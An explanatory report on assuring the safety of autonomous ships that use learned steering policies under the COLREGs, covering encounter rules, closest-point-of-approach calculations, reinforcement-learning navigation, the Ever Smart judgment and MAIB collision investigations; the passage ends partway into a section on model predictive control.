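# Safety Assurance for Learning-Based Autonomous Ships Under the Collision Regulations

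## The collision rules and how an autonomous ship steers

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972, known as the COLREGs, sets out how vessels keep a lookout, which of two vessels gives way when they meet, and which lights and sound signals they use. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers it. An autonomous ship meets the same traffic as any other ship, but software does some or all of the steering that an officer on the bridge would otherwise do. If some of that software consists of neural networks trained on data or in simulation, it is not obvious what grounds there are for trusting the ship to keep clear of other vessels.

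The convention dates from October 1972 and took effect in July 1977. Under Article I, states that join undertake to give effect to the rules (University of Oslo, *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs)*, 1972). More than 160 states have joined, including Somalia in June 2026 (Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty register, *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972*). The treaty binds states, which then bind ships through their own laws. In the United States, a statute applies the rules to all public and private vessels under American jurisdiction on the high seas and connected waters (reprinted in U.S. Coast Guard, *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*). Harbour and river authorities may add special rules, which must stay as close to the COLREGs as possible.

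Rule 3 defines a vessel as any watercraft that people use, or could use, for transport on water, and does not require it to have a crew. On its face, this includes an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), which has nobody aboard and is steered remotely, by software or by both. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *A review on COLREGs-compliant navigation of autonomous surface vehicles* that an autonomous ship must obey the rules to operate lawfully. Rule 2 does assume that people are involved, since it holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting the rules or the ordinary precautions of seamen. None of the amendments listed in IMO's *COLREG*, the latest in force since 2016, concerns ships without crews. IMO has instead written a separate code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026.

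### The rules for an encounter

The COLREGs contain 41 rules and four annexes, but only Rules 4 to 19 govern steering. These are grouped by visibility. One group always applies, another applies only to vessels in sight of one another, and Rule 19 applies to vessels that cannot see each other in or near fog, heavy rain or similar conditions. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) reprints the full text for American mariners.

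Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight, by hearing and by any other suitable means. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, one at which the vessel can still take effective action and stop in a suitable distance. Under this rule, a mariner must weigh visibility, traffic, stopping distance and turning ability, wind and current, depth of water and, on ships with radar, the chance that the radar misses small craft. Rule 7 requires a vessel to use all appropriate means to find out whether a risk of collision exists, and to assume that one does if there is doubt. The classic test is the compass bearing, the direction in which the other vessel lies, measured from north. If that bearing hardly changes as the vessel approaches, there is a risk. Even if the bearing changes, there may still be a risk, especially near a very large ship or a tow, or at close range.

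Under Rule 8, avoiding action should be early, decisive and consistent with good seamanship. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar, and ships should avoid a series of small changes. The vessels should pass at a safe distance, and the one taking action has to keep checking until the other is past and clear. A ship that needs more time should slow down or stop. A large turn adds distance and uses more energy, so a program that optimised only for efficiency would avoid it. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* that the sharp manoeuvre also serves as communication between ships.

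Once two vessels are in sight of each other, the geometry decides who does what:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel overtakes when it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the beam being the direction straight out to the side. Measured from the other vessel's bow, that is more than 112.5 degrees. The overtaking vessel keeps clear until it is past, and a later change of bearing does not release it.
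- **Head-on (Rule 14).** When two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses with a risk of collision, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side (left to left).
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, does not cross ahead.

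A mariner who is unsure whether their vessel is overtaking another must assume that it is, and a mariner who is unsure whether an encounter is head-on must likewise assume that it is. At night, mariners can judge the angle of approach from the other vessel's lights. Its coloured sidelights shine from dead ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam, where the overtaking sector begins, so a mariner who approaches and sees only the sternlight is overtaking.

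Rules 16 and 17 then assign the duties. The give-way vessel must take early and substantial action to keep out of the other's way. The stand-on vessel's duty changes during the encounter. At first it must keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes clear that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must manoeuvre once the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. If it manoeuvres in a crossing before it has to, it should not turn to port for a vessel on its own port side, because the give-way vessel may be turning to starboard at the same time, which would put the two back on a collision course.

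Rule 18 ranks vessels by how freely they can move. A power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing, a vessel restricted in its ability to manoeuvre (a dredger at work, for instance) and a vessel not under command, meaning one that some exceptional circumstance prevents from manoeuvring. Sailing vessels give way to the last three, and fishing vessels, so far as possible, to the last two. Overtaking overrides the ranking, so a sailing yacht that overtakes a tanker has to keep clear of it. An autonomous ship's software therefore has to work out what kind of vessel it has met and what that vessel is doing, as well as its position and speed.

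In restricted visibility no ship is the stand-on vessel, because the rules that create one apply only to vessels in sight of one another. Under Rule 19, a ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether a close encounter is developing and, if so, take avoiding action in good time. As far as possible, it should avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of the beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, or turning towards a vessel abeam or behind. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, and stop if necessary, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision.

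### The closest point of approach and a worked crossing

Collision-avoidance software usually starts from a numerical relative of the bearing test. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the moment and distance at which two vessels will be nearest if neither changes course or speed. To derive it, call the vessel whose steering is in question own ship and the vessel it meets the other ship. Let p be the other ship's position minus own ship's, and v the other ship's velocity minus own ship's. After t seconds the separation is p + tv, and its squared length is

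|p + tv|² = |p|² + 2t(p·v) + t²|v|²

This is a parabola in t with a single lowest point. The derivative, 2(p·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero at

time of CPA = −(p·v)/|v|²

and the distance at CPA is the length of p + tv at that time. A negative time means that the ships are already drawing apart. If v is zero the ships move in parallel at the same speed, their distance never changes and the formula does not apply.

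Suppose two ships are crossing in open water. Own ship heads north at 7 m/s, about 13.6 knots. The other ship is 3,000 m east and 3,000 m north of it, heading west at 7 m/s. With east as the first coordinate, the relative position is p = (3000, 3000) and the relative velocity is v = (−7, 0) − (0, 7) = (−7, −7). Then p·v = −42,000 and |v|² = 98, so the time of CPA is about 429 s, or about seven minutes. At that time p + tv = (0, 0), so the ships collide. Because v points straight back along p, the other ship stays exactly northeast of own ship until the collision, which is the steady bearing described in Rule 7.

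Both ships are power-driven and in sight of each other, and neither has priority under Rule 18. The other ship is 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, and own ship is 45 degrees off the other's port bow, far forward of the 112.5-degree limit for overtaking. This is therefore a crossing, and own ship must give way while the other stands on. (In fog, with only radar contact, both would have to act.) If the other ship holds its course and speed, the outcomes of some possible actions are as follows.

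| Own ship's action | Time of CPA, from the start | Passing distance | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 429 s | 0 m | Collision |
| 20° to starboard at once | 364 s | about 740 m | Astern of the other ship |
| 30° to starboard at once | 338 s | about 1,100 m | Astern of the other ship |
| 30° to starboard after 214 s | 383 s | about 550 m | Astern of the other ship |
| 30° to port at once | 585 s | about 1,100 m | Ahead of the other ship |

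Because the two ships travel at the same speed, a turn of θ degrees rotates their relative velocity by θ/2, so the formula |p| sin(θ/2) gives a quick check of the passing distances. At the start, |p| is 4,243 m. Waiting until half the time to collision has passed halves both |p| and the passing distance for a given turn.

The figures ignore ships' size and the time they take to turn. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, stress that a ship's inertia and slow response leave little room for late correction. The figures also make a larger assumption, that the other ship will hold its course. Hu and colleagues explain that programs assume this because they seldom have enough information about the other vessel's dynamics to predict its motion better. The assumption fails in a head-on meeting,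 where Rule 14 requires both ships to turn, and some systems use a motion model with a turning rate for such meetings.

### From sensors to rudder

Hu and colleagues divide an autonomous navigation system into four modules. Perception and localisation establishes where the ship is and what surrounds it. Route planning picks a path to the destination that avoids land and other fixed hazards. Collision avoidance departs from that route when another vessel makes it unsafe, and vessel control operates the engine and rudder to follow the resulting path.

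*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the sensors a ship can use to perceive its surroundings, each of which has different weaknesses. Radar measures range and direction over long distances. Long-wave S-band radar works well in bad weather but resolves small targets poorly, while X-band radar detects smaller objects but is more affected by rain and snow. Cameras show what kind of vessel is nearby, unless haze or darkness hides it. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is accurate to about two centimetres but only at short range. AIS, the Automatic Identification System by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, works in any weather, but it updates slowly, and a crew can switch it off or send false data. Many small craft are also not required to carry AIS. According to Larsen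 and colleagues, the requirement covers ships above 300 tonnes on international voyages, cargo ships above 500 tonnes and all passenger ships.

Software next matches the radar echoes, camera detections and AIS messages that come from the same vessel (fusion) and follows that vessel over time (tracking). This produces a list of nearby vessels with their estimated positions and velocities, the p and v in the CPA formula. Some systems also forecast what each vessel will do next.

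The collision-avoidance module first computes the risk for each vessel on that list, often from the CPA. Where there is a risk, it decides which encounter rule applies and whether the other ship is complying. It then plans a new local path and sends a course and speed to a controller, which converts them into rudder angle and thrust. As the ship moves, new measurements come in and the loop repeats.

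An autonomous ship can do all of this without machine learning. The planner of Patil and colleagues considers only vessels for which the time to the closest point of approach and the distance at that point both fall below set thresholds. For each one, it calculates which of own ship's velocities would lead to a collision if both ships kept their course and speed (the velocity obstacle). It rules out these velocities and those on the side that the COLREGs forbid, then picks the remaining velocity closest to own ship's desired velocity. If none remain, it commands a stop. An engineer can see which constraint produced a given turn.

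Learned components can replace or assist several steps in this chain. Neural networks commonly recognise vessels in camera images. Others, trained on archives of AIS tracks, forecast where a vessel will go. The most consequential use is in the avoidance decision, where a network chooses the manoeuvre. An error in the camera network gives the planner a wrong picture, which radar or AIS may correct, but a wrong choice of manoeuvre goes straight to the rudder unless something intercepts it.

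### Learned policies and reinforcement learning

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn observations into steering and speed commands. The usual training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy controls a ship, nearly always a simulated one, over many practice voyages called episodes. After each command, the simulator returns a number called the reward, calculated with a formula the engineers wrote. Training adjusts the network to maximize the total reward over an episode. The policy generates its own data by trying different commands, so RL doesn't need the examples that people must label with the right answers for supervised learning.

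*Sim2Sea* gives a concrete case. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, trained a policy for a 17-ton vessel in crowded coastal waters. Formally they set the task up as a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the command, and that the policy sees only part of the situation. The parts are these:

- The state is the vessel's own condition plus the positions and velocities of everything around it.
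- The observation is what satellite positioning, AIS, radar and the chart reveal of that state.
- The action is one of eighteen headings spread around the full circle, roughly 20 degrees apart.
- The reward is positive for progress towards the goal and strongly positive on arrival. It is strongly negative for a collision or for leaving the permitted area, slightly negative for every step that passes, and negative for coming too near an obstacle.

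The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limits how much each update can change the policy. A geometric check removes headings that would cause a collision within a few steps. On the real vessel, the policy picks a heading once a second while the speed setting stays fixed at 10 knots. A conventional PID controller converts the heading and speed into rudder and throttle commands, using a feedback loop that corrects for the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A qualified operator stays in the cabin and can take over.

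A policy can also do some of the controller's work. Larsen and colleagues let their policy set the forward thrust and turning force directly, on a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship in calm water. This gives the network more freedom and leaves less conventional control between its output and the ship's motion.

### Compliance, collisions and assurance

Reports about autonomous ships often run together three claims that need different evidence.

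A ship complies with the rules if it does what the COLREGs require in the encounter it is in. It can avoid a collision without complying, as the last row of the table above shows. A 30-degree turn to port clears the other ship by the same 1,100 m as a 30-degree turn to starboard, so a test that recorded only distances would score them equally. But the port turn takes own ship across the other's bow, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid when circumstances allow, as they do in open water. It also leaves own ship in front of a vessel that may start to manoeuvre under Rule 17. A ship can also comply and still be in a collision, for example if it is the stand-on vessel and the other ship never gives way.

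The *Sim2Sea* results show that a policy can score well on avoiding collisions without being tested on whether it follows the COLREGs. The reward that Cui and colleagues describe has no term for the COLREGs. They compared their policy with one that earned a bonus for rule-compliant actions. In simulation, their policy reached its goal in 93% and 90% of runs in two scenarios, compared with 83% and 77% for the rule-rewarded policy. They measured success, length of voyage and number of unsafe headings encountered, but did not count broken rules. The comparison therefore supports a claim about arriving without a collision, but does not show which policy another mariner would have found easier to predict.

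Safety assurance is justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in future encounters, for a stated use and in stated conditions, whereas compliance and collisions are facts about past encounters. Engineers set out the reasons for this confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence such as proofs, test results and operating records. A collision-free record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a ship completes 1,000 independent encounters without a collision, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its collision rate is below about 3 in 1,000 for similar encounters. A busy ship could meet 1,000 vessels within months, so a rate near that bound would be far too high.

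The safety argument is harder to build for a learned policy than for a planner like that of Patil and colleagues, where a reviewer can inspect the constraint that enforces a starboard turn and check whether it is right. Engineers write the learned policy's reward, but the policy learns the turn in training, so the reviewer needs another way to show that the network will make that turn in crossings nobody simulated.

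## What the rules leave to judgement

A reviewer checking whether a learned policy makes the right turn has to know which turn the COLREGs require, and the text often does not specify it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes people applying the rules in three steps: assessing the situation, deciding which rule applies and then acting. This process leaves their decisions open to subjective error.

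The word "ambiguity" is commonly used for four different problems in the rules. The rules name quantities without giving numbers. They leave some decisions to good seamanship. They assign duties between two vessels, although a ship may be meeting three at once. And they often make the right action depend on what the other crew is about to do. An engineer can define "ample time" as a number of minutes, but cannot use a fixed number to determine whether the tanker ahead intends to turn.

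### Quantities without numbers

Under Rule 8, avoiding action must be "positive, made in ample time" and must result in "passing at a safe distance". Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action". Rule 14 applies to ships on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses". The rules do not give figures for any of these phrases.

Judges have had to supply figures when dividing the blame for a collision. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026) gives the following rough values for vessels in sight of one another, drawn from English judgments and navigation handbooks.

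| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| When should the give-way vessel act? | About 12 minutes before the expected collision |
| How far off should it pass ahead of the other ship? | At least 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) |
| How far off should it pass astern, or on an opposite course? | At least 0.5 nautical miles (926 m) |
| When may the stand-on vessel act in a crossing? | Between about 9 and 5 minutes before |
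| When must the stand-on vessel act? | Probably not until 5 minutes before, or later |

The worked crossing in the previous section starts 429 seconds (just over seven minutes) before the collision. By the judges' figures, own ship should have acted almost five minutes before the example starts, when the ships were about 7,100 m apart. At the start of the example, the other ship may already manoeuvre for itself. Of the immediate turns in the earlier table, only 30 degrees to starboard meets the judges' figures. Turning 20 degrees to starboard takes own ship too close astern of the other ship, and turning 30 degrees to port takes it ahead by less than the full mile the judges expect.

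Own ship would need to turn about 25 degrees to starboard to pass half a mile astern. Twelve minutes before the collision, about 15 degrees would have been enough. But Rule 8 also requires the turn to be "readily apparent" to the other crew, and one that small might not be. A policy that optimised for the smallest sufficient turn could therefore satisfy one phrase of the rule and violate another.

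The figures are only a guide. MAIB notes that traffic, visibility, speed, manoeuvrability and nearby hazards all affect them. They also come mostly from disputes between large merchant ships, and a ten-metre USV that can turn in a few of its own lengths may not need half a mile.

"Nearly reciprocal" raises a different difficulty because it determines which rule applies. Suppose own ship is heading north and meets another ship 6,000 m away, 5 degrees to the right of its bow. Both are moving at 7 m/s, and the other ship's course is 10 degrees away from exactly opposite. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide after 430 seconds. Both must turn to starboard if this is a head-on meeting, but if it is a crossing, own ship must give way while the other holds its course.

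When two equally fast ships both turn by θ in the same direction, their relative velocity rotates by θ, twice as much as when only one turns. If own ship treats the meeting as head-on and turns 15 degrees to starboard, it expects the other to do the same, which should leave about 1,550 m between them as they pass. If the other ship instead treats the meeting as a crossing and holds its course, they pass 780 m apart. A port turn would be worse, because if own ship turned 15 degrees to port while the other turned 15 degrees to starboard, the two rotations would cancel, the bearing would stay the same and the ships would still collide.

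Under Rule 14, a mariner in any doubt about whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is. A program with a single cut-off angle has no category for doubtful cases. If the cut-off is 6 degrees, it classes a ship at 5.9 degrees as head-on and a ship at 6.1 degrees as crossing, although the error in the measured bearing may be larger than the 0.2-degree difference between them. For the program to apply this part of Rule 14, engineers have to decide how wide a band of angles counts as doubtful.

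### Good seamanship and the Ever Smart case

Rule 2 adds to the written rules, because complying with them does not excuse a crew that neglects "the ordinary practice of seamen". It also permits a departure from them when one is "necessary to avoid immediate danger". In 2021, the UK Supreme Court rejected a version of the argument that good seamanship can override any particular rule, which a programmer might infer from Rule 2.

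The case arose from a collision between the container ship Ever Smart and the tanker Alexandra 1 outside Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, on the night of 11 February 2015. Ever Smart was leaving port along a dredged channel. Alexandra 1 was waiting near the entrance for a pilot, moving at about two knots while its course varied between 81 and 127 degrees. According to the judgment in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (Briggs and Hamblen, 2021), the ships approached each other on a steady bearing for 23 minutes. Alexandra 1 had Ever Smart on its starboard side, which would make Alexandra 1 the give-way vessel under Rule 15.

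Alexandra 1's owners replied that the crossing rules did not apply because the ship was not on a steady course. They also argued that a ship preparing to enter a narrow channel was instead governed by the narrow channel rule, which requires ships to keep to the starboard side. The High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed. They held Ever Smart 80% liable because it had kept a poor lookout, gone too fast and strayed to the wrong side of the channel.

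The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed both rulings on the crossing rules. It relied on the bearing test in Rule 7 to decide the steady-course question. A ship can keep the same bearing while its course varies, and another crew may be unable to see small changes of course at night, but almost any vessel can take bearings. If the crossing rules did not apply, neither ship would have priority. The owners of Alexandra 1 suggested that good seamanship could fill the gap. In its own summary of *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021), the court said it is safer for both ships to know which must keep clear than for each to take unspecified seamanlike action without knowing what the other will do.

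*The Application of the Collision Regulations* (Jackson, 2022) sets out the three groups of vessels that the court distinguished near a channel entrance: those crossing it on their way elsewhere, those on their final approach and lining up with the correct side of the channel, and those waiting to enter. The narrow-channel rule displaces the crossing rules only for ships that are lining up. Alexandra 1 was waiting, so it should have kept clear. When the High Court divided the damage again in *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* (2022), Ever Smart still bore 70%, because with a proper lookout it could have avoided the consequences of Alexandra 1's failure to keep clear.

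A program that waits for another ship's course to settle before it classifies the encounter would repeat the mistake that the Supreme Court corrected. It would also have to judge whether a slow ship near a channel is waiting or lining up to enter. Radar does not measure this, although the ship's position and the pilot boat's movements may give clues. The boundary of the overtaking rule is precise, but "nearly reciprocal" in the head-on rule is much less so, although Briggs and Hamblen describe both boundaries as precise.

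The judges also read the permission to depart from the rules narrowly. The danger must be immediate and the departure necessary, and they quote a legal textbook's requirement for clear proof that following the rules would have caused the danger. For an autonomous ship, such proof would have to include a record of the compliant manoeuvres its software evaluated and the outcome it predicted for each. The ruling binds only British courts, but the judges aimed for a reading that courts elsewhere could share, and Jackson expects the ruling to have influence abroad.

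### Duties to more than one vessel

Rule 17 covers cases where "one of two vessels" has to keep out of the way. A third ship, Ship A, now joins the worked crossing. It starts 3,000 m west and 3,000 m north of own ship and heads east at 7 m/s. Ship B still approaches from starboard, and all three ships will reach the same point after 429 seconds.

Own ship must turn to give way to B, but must hold its course to stand on for A. B must also hold its course, to stand on for own ship, but it is meeting A head-on and has to turn to starboard.

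Briggs and Hamblen resolve most of this conflict. Where the duty to hold course and speed clashes with another rule, the stand-on vessel may do what the other rule requires, and the give-way vessel must still keep clear of it. Own ship may therefore turn to avoid B, and A must still keep clear. They build on older decisions, which held that a ship kept its "course and speed" when it slowed for a pilot or followed a river bend, because it was continuing the manoeuvre it was visibly engaged in. A compliance test that penalised the stand-on vessel for every change of heading would be stricter than the law.

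If own ship alone turns 30 degrees to starboard, it passes 1,100 m astern of B but 1,100 m ahead of A, which is closer than the judges' one-mile figure. If all three ships turn 30 degrees to starboard, own ship passes each of the others at about 2,100 m, and A and B pass each other at 3,000 m.

The judges allow this only if the stand-on vessel's purpose is reasonably apparent to the give-way vessel, here A. If B is a small boat that A has not detected, own ship seems to be turning across A's bow for no reason. If A then turned 30 degrees to port, A and own ship would be back on a collision course. The rules also give no order of priority for when shallow water or a fourth ship blocks the starboard turn. Own ship can slow down or stop under Rule 8, but this also changes the motion that A was relying on.

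Human crews also become confused in such situations. MAIB recalls a 2013 collision in the Dover Strait. The officer on the cargo ship Paula C altered course to avoid a fishing trawler, became unsure what to do next and turned into the path of the bulk carrier Darya Gayatri. A well-meant radio call from the coastguard almost certainly contributed to the turn.

### What the other crew expects

Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel may act once it "becomes apparent" that the other ship is failing to give way properly. This requires each crew to judge what the other intends, and in two fatal or near-fatal collisions both crews misjudged the other's intentions.

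The 274-metre tanker Apache and the 9.9-metre trawler Serinah collided in the Firth of Clyde, in Scotland, on 25 April 2024, in good visibility and a smooth sea. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the crude oil tanker* (2026), Serinah was towing a net in clockwise circles, so Rule 18 required Apache to keep clear. Apache's officers had often seen fishing boats come close and turn away at the last moment, and they expected Serinah to do the same. The deckhand steering Serinah had no formal training in the rules and had been told by another participant on a safety course that all other vessels must keep out of the way of a boat that is fishing.

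Serinah's deckhand put the helm hard over when the ships were 0.8 nautical miles apart, but the net kept the boat from turning quickly. Apache held its course and speed, although it had about four miles of navigable water on either side. Its second officer selected Serinah on the radar only 38 seconds before the collision. An alarm sounded immediately, showing a predicted closest approach of 0.3 miles, but the radar had only just begun to track the boat, and the prediction assumed a straight course that Serinah was not following. Serinah sank, and its three crew survived.

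Apache's officers predicted the boat's behaviour from that of earlier boats, much as a statistical forecast would. A network trained on AIS tracks could learn to do the same and be right in most encounters. But Apache was the give-way vessel, so it had to keep clear even if its officers expected the other boat to move.

Verity and Polesie collided before dawn on 24 October 2023 in a part of the German Bight where ships follow one-way lanes. Verity, a 91-metre cargo ship, was heading north-northwest at 8 knots. Polesie, a 190-metre bulk carrier, was heading west at 11 knots on Verity's starboard side, so Verity had to give way. More than half an hour before the collision, Polesie's AIS receiver showed that the two would pass within 0.2 nautical miles of each other.

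Polesie's planned route included a turn to port, which would have let Verity pass about 0.7 miles ahead. Verity's officer, who may have been counting on this turn, told the shore traffic service that Verity would hold its course and speed. But Polesie passed the planned turning point without turning. Four minutes later, with the ships 1.5 miles apart, Polesie's officer began a series of small turns to port on the autopilot.

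The traffic service radioed Verity, whose officer agreed to turn to starboard and pass behind Polesie. Polesie's officer learned of this plan only from the shore, because ships on that radio channel could not hear one another. Verity then turned slowly to starboard while Polesie turned further to port. With less than half a mile between the ships, the traffic service urgently told Polesie to go to starboard, the direction in which Verity was moving, and Polesie's officer obeyed. Verity sank within minutes of the collision, and five of its seven crew died. MAIB could not establish why the officers acted as they did, because Verity's officer had died and Polesie's did not explain the delayed turn.

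The investigators judged Polesie's two turns to port differently. The first, which began almost seven minutes before the collision, broke Rule 17 in two ways, because Polesie changed course too early and turned to port. By two and a half minutes before the collision, Verity could no longer avoid it alone, so Rule 17 required Polesie to take whatever action would best help to avoid it. MAIB concluded that a port turn at that point could have prevented the collision if the officer had put the wheel hard over. A program that banned port turns for the stand-on vessel throughout an encounter would have ruled out that turn.

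### How reliably people follow the rules

Similar failures have occurred in other encounters. MAIB received reports of 283 collisions involving fishing vessels between 2014 and 2023, 154 of them involving boats under 15 metres. In October 2022, a fishing boat and a container ship in the Firth of Clyde each expected the other to keep clear, and they passed about 185 m apart after both manoeuvred late. In October 2024, a drifting chemical tanker made no attempt to keep clear of a boat that was fishing near Teesport, and the two passed within about 75 m. The UK's Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents said in MAIB's *Apache/Serinah report and safety flyer published* (2026) that compliance with the rules "cannot be assumed or guaranteed".

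Accident records cannot show how often people comply, because they leave out encounters that go well. Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions, which has the same limitation. It gives no error rate per encounter, so it does not show that software would do better.

Some departures from the rules are local custom. MAIB observes that smaller vessels in the German Bight often turn late, avoid bold changes of course and accept close passes. An autonomous ship there needs to expect this behaviour from others. If its steering policy learns from recorded traffic, it will learn the custom along with the rules.

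### Whether to change the rules

One proposed remedy is to write numbers into the COLREGs. Software needs a number for "ample time" anyway, and if each manufacturer picks its own, two autonomous ships may use different thresholds for when to act. Judges and shipping companies already use approximate figures. The standing orders on Apache called for a closest approach of at least two miles and 15 minutes in open sea, and one mile in coastal waters.

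The opposing view is that the wording is vague because no one can list all the circumstances in advance. A mile of clearance, for example, is reasonable in the open sea but impossible in many harbours. MAIB examined whether ambiguity in the rules had contributed to the loss of Verity and found no need to amend them. Both crews had room to pass at a safe distance but accepted a smaller one. Briggs and Hamblen also object on practical grounds, insisting that the rules must work for every vessel, including a dinghy with an outboard motor and no radar, whose crew can take a bearing but cannot measure a CPA.

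Apache's standing orders also show that a numerical limit does not help if officers ignore it. Supporters of numerical limits can reply that software will apply its limit every time. But it will also do so where the limit is unsuitable, which is the danger that concerns opponents.

One compromise is to leave the convention unchanged and put the numbers in a specification for a particular ship and stretch of water, where engineers can turn them into formulas. This gives a reviewer something definite to test. But two ships from different manufacturers may still act at incompatible times, so the case for a common standard remains strongest for meetings between autonomous ships.

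Another proposal is to add provisions for autonomous ships, such as a special signal or a place in the Rule 18 ranking. Rule 2 was written for ships with a master and crew, and other mariners might behave more sensibly if they knew that nobody was aboard. But a special status helps only when others can recognise it. Serinah was displaying the correct shape for a fishing vessel, but MAIB found that Apache's officers could not make it out at a distance, and Serinah had no AIS. An autonomous ship could broadcast its status by AIS, but many of the small craft it meets would have no receiver. Priority also carries the risk that crews will rely on it for too long, as Serinah's deckhand did.

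### Lookout by sight and hearing

Rule 5 requires a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". On a strict reading, sight and hearing mean human senses, and because the rule lists them separately from other means, instruments can supplement a human lookout but not replace one. A ship with nobody keeping watch on board would therefore break the rule, however good its sensors are.

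A functional reading is based on the rule's stated purpose, which is a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. The text does not specify who must do the seeing, and cameras and microphones receive the same light and sound as eyes and ears.

The judgment in Ever Smart limits what could comply under the functional reading, although the case did not raise this question. Briggs and Hamblen confirm that ships are "in sight" of each other only when one can see the other visually, and that detection by radar or AIS does not count. A ship with no cameras could therefore not tell whether to apply the crossing rules or Rule 19, the rule for restricted visibility. The court's nautical advisers added that basic radar may not show that another ship has turned, whereas someone watching the ship can see the change in its aspect (the side it presents).

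A lookout by hearing includes understanding what is heard. The High Court faulted Alexandra 1 for a poor lookout by ear because its master misunderstood a radio conversation between the port and a tug and wrongly concluded that Ever Smart would pass behind him. A machine held to that standard would have to recognise fog signals and the five short blasts that express doubt, and work out which ship a speaker on the radio means.

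Human lookouts do not always meet the standard in Rule 5 either. MAIB reports that ships often have no separate lookout at night, and that the seamen on Polesie regularly cleaned hatches after port calls instead of keeping watch. A camera system could improve on that practice and still not meet Rule 5.

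## Writing the rules as formulas

After engineers choose numbers for phrases such as "ample time", they still have to write the rules in a form that software can check. The simplest form is a geometric test on the ships' present positions and velocities. A planner can also predict the results of several manoeuvres and score them with a penalty formula. A third option is to write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

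### Sectors and velocity obstacles

Programs usually classify an encounter by dividing the horizon around own ship into sectors. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) uses four. The front sector reaches 5 degrees to either side of the bow, the right and left sectors run from there to 112.5 degrees, and the rear sector covers the rest. The classification also depends on the other ship's heading. In a head-on meeting, the other ship is in the front sector and its heading is within 5 degrees of opposite to own ship's. In a crossing where own ship gives way, the other ship is in the right sector and points towards own ship's left.

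Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two of their encounter classes can apply at once, but this does not guarantee that one always applies. Suppose the other ship in the previous section's nearly reciprocal meeting is 4 degrees off own ship's bow instead of 5. At equal speeds and on a steady bearing, its course is then 8 degrees from opposite. That is too far from opposite for a head-on meeting, and the ship is too close to the bow for a crossing. Rule 14 would treat a doubtful case like this as head-on, but the definitions as printed impose no duty until the ships are close enough to trigger a separate emergency rule. Yet the proof that their software implements the whole set of rules relies on some class applying whenever a collision is possible. A wider front sector would include this ship. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which develops real-time monitoring of such rules, uses 10 degrees to either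 side.

Risk of collision is calculated separately. The distance at CPA shows whether the risk exists for one velocity, and the velocity obstacle shows this for every velocity own ship could choose. In the construction, own ship is a point and the other ship is surrounded by a circle whose radius R is the separation the ships need. The two tangents from own ship to the circle form a cone. If own ship's velocity relative to the other ship points into this cone, the ships will pass closer than R. Adding the other ship's velocity to each relative velocity in the cone gives the velocity obstacle, which is the set of own-ship velocities to avoid.

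The half-angle of the cone is arcsin(R/|p|), where |p| is the distance between the ships. In the worked crossing, |p| is 4,243 m. If R is the half nautical mile (926 m) that English judges expect of a ship passing astern, the half-angle is 12.6 degrees. The relative velocity rotates by half of own ship's turn, so own ship must turn 25 degrees to leave the cone, as before.

Either tangent leads to safety, so Patil and colleagues use the COLREGs to choose between them. When an encounter calls for a starboard manoeuvre, their planner requires the new velocity to lie beyond the starboard tangent. When the rules prescribe no side, it takes the tangent that better suits the current velocity. Each nearby ship then adds one linear constraint on velocity, which keeps the calculation fast.

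Krasowski and Althoff object that geometric thresholds usually miss how duties develop over time. A planner that uses only the current state can turn 5 degrees now and another 5 degrees a minute later, making the series of small changes that Rule 8 discourages. The planner also needs a record of how an encounter began, because an overtaking vessel must keep clear even after the bearing changes.

### Predicted manoeuvres and their costs

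Model predictive control plans further ahead by using a model of the ship to simulate candidate manoeuvres over the next few minutes. The software scores each predicted track, carries out the first part of the best one and repeats the process with new measurements. The score is usually a sum of penalties for coming too close, leaving the planned route and breaking the COLREGs.

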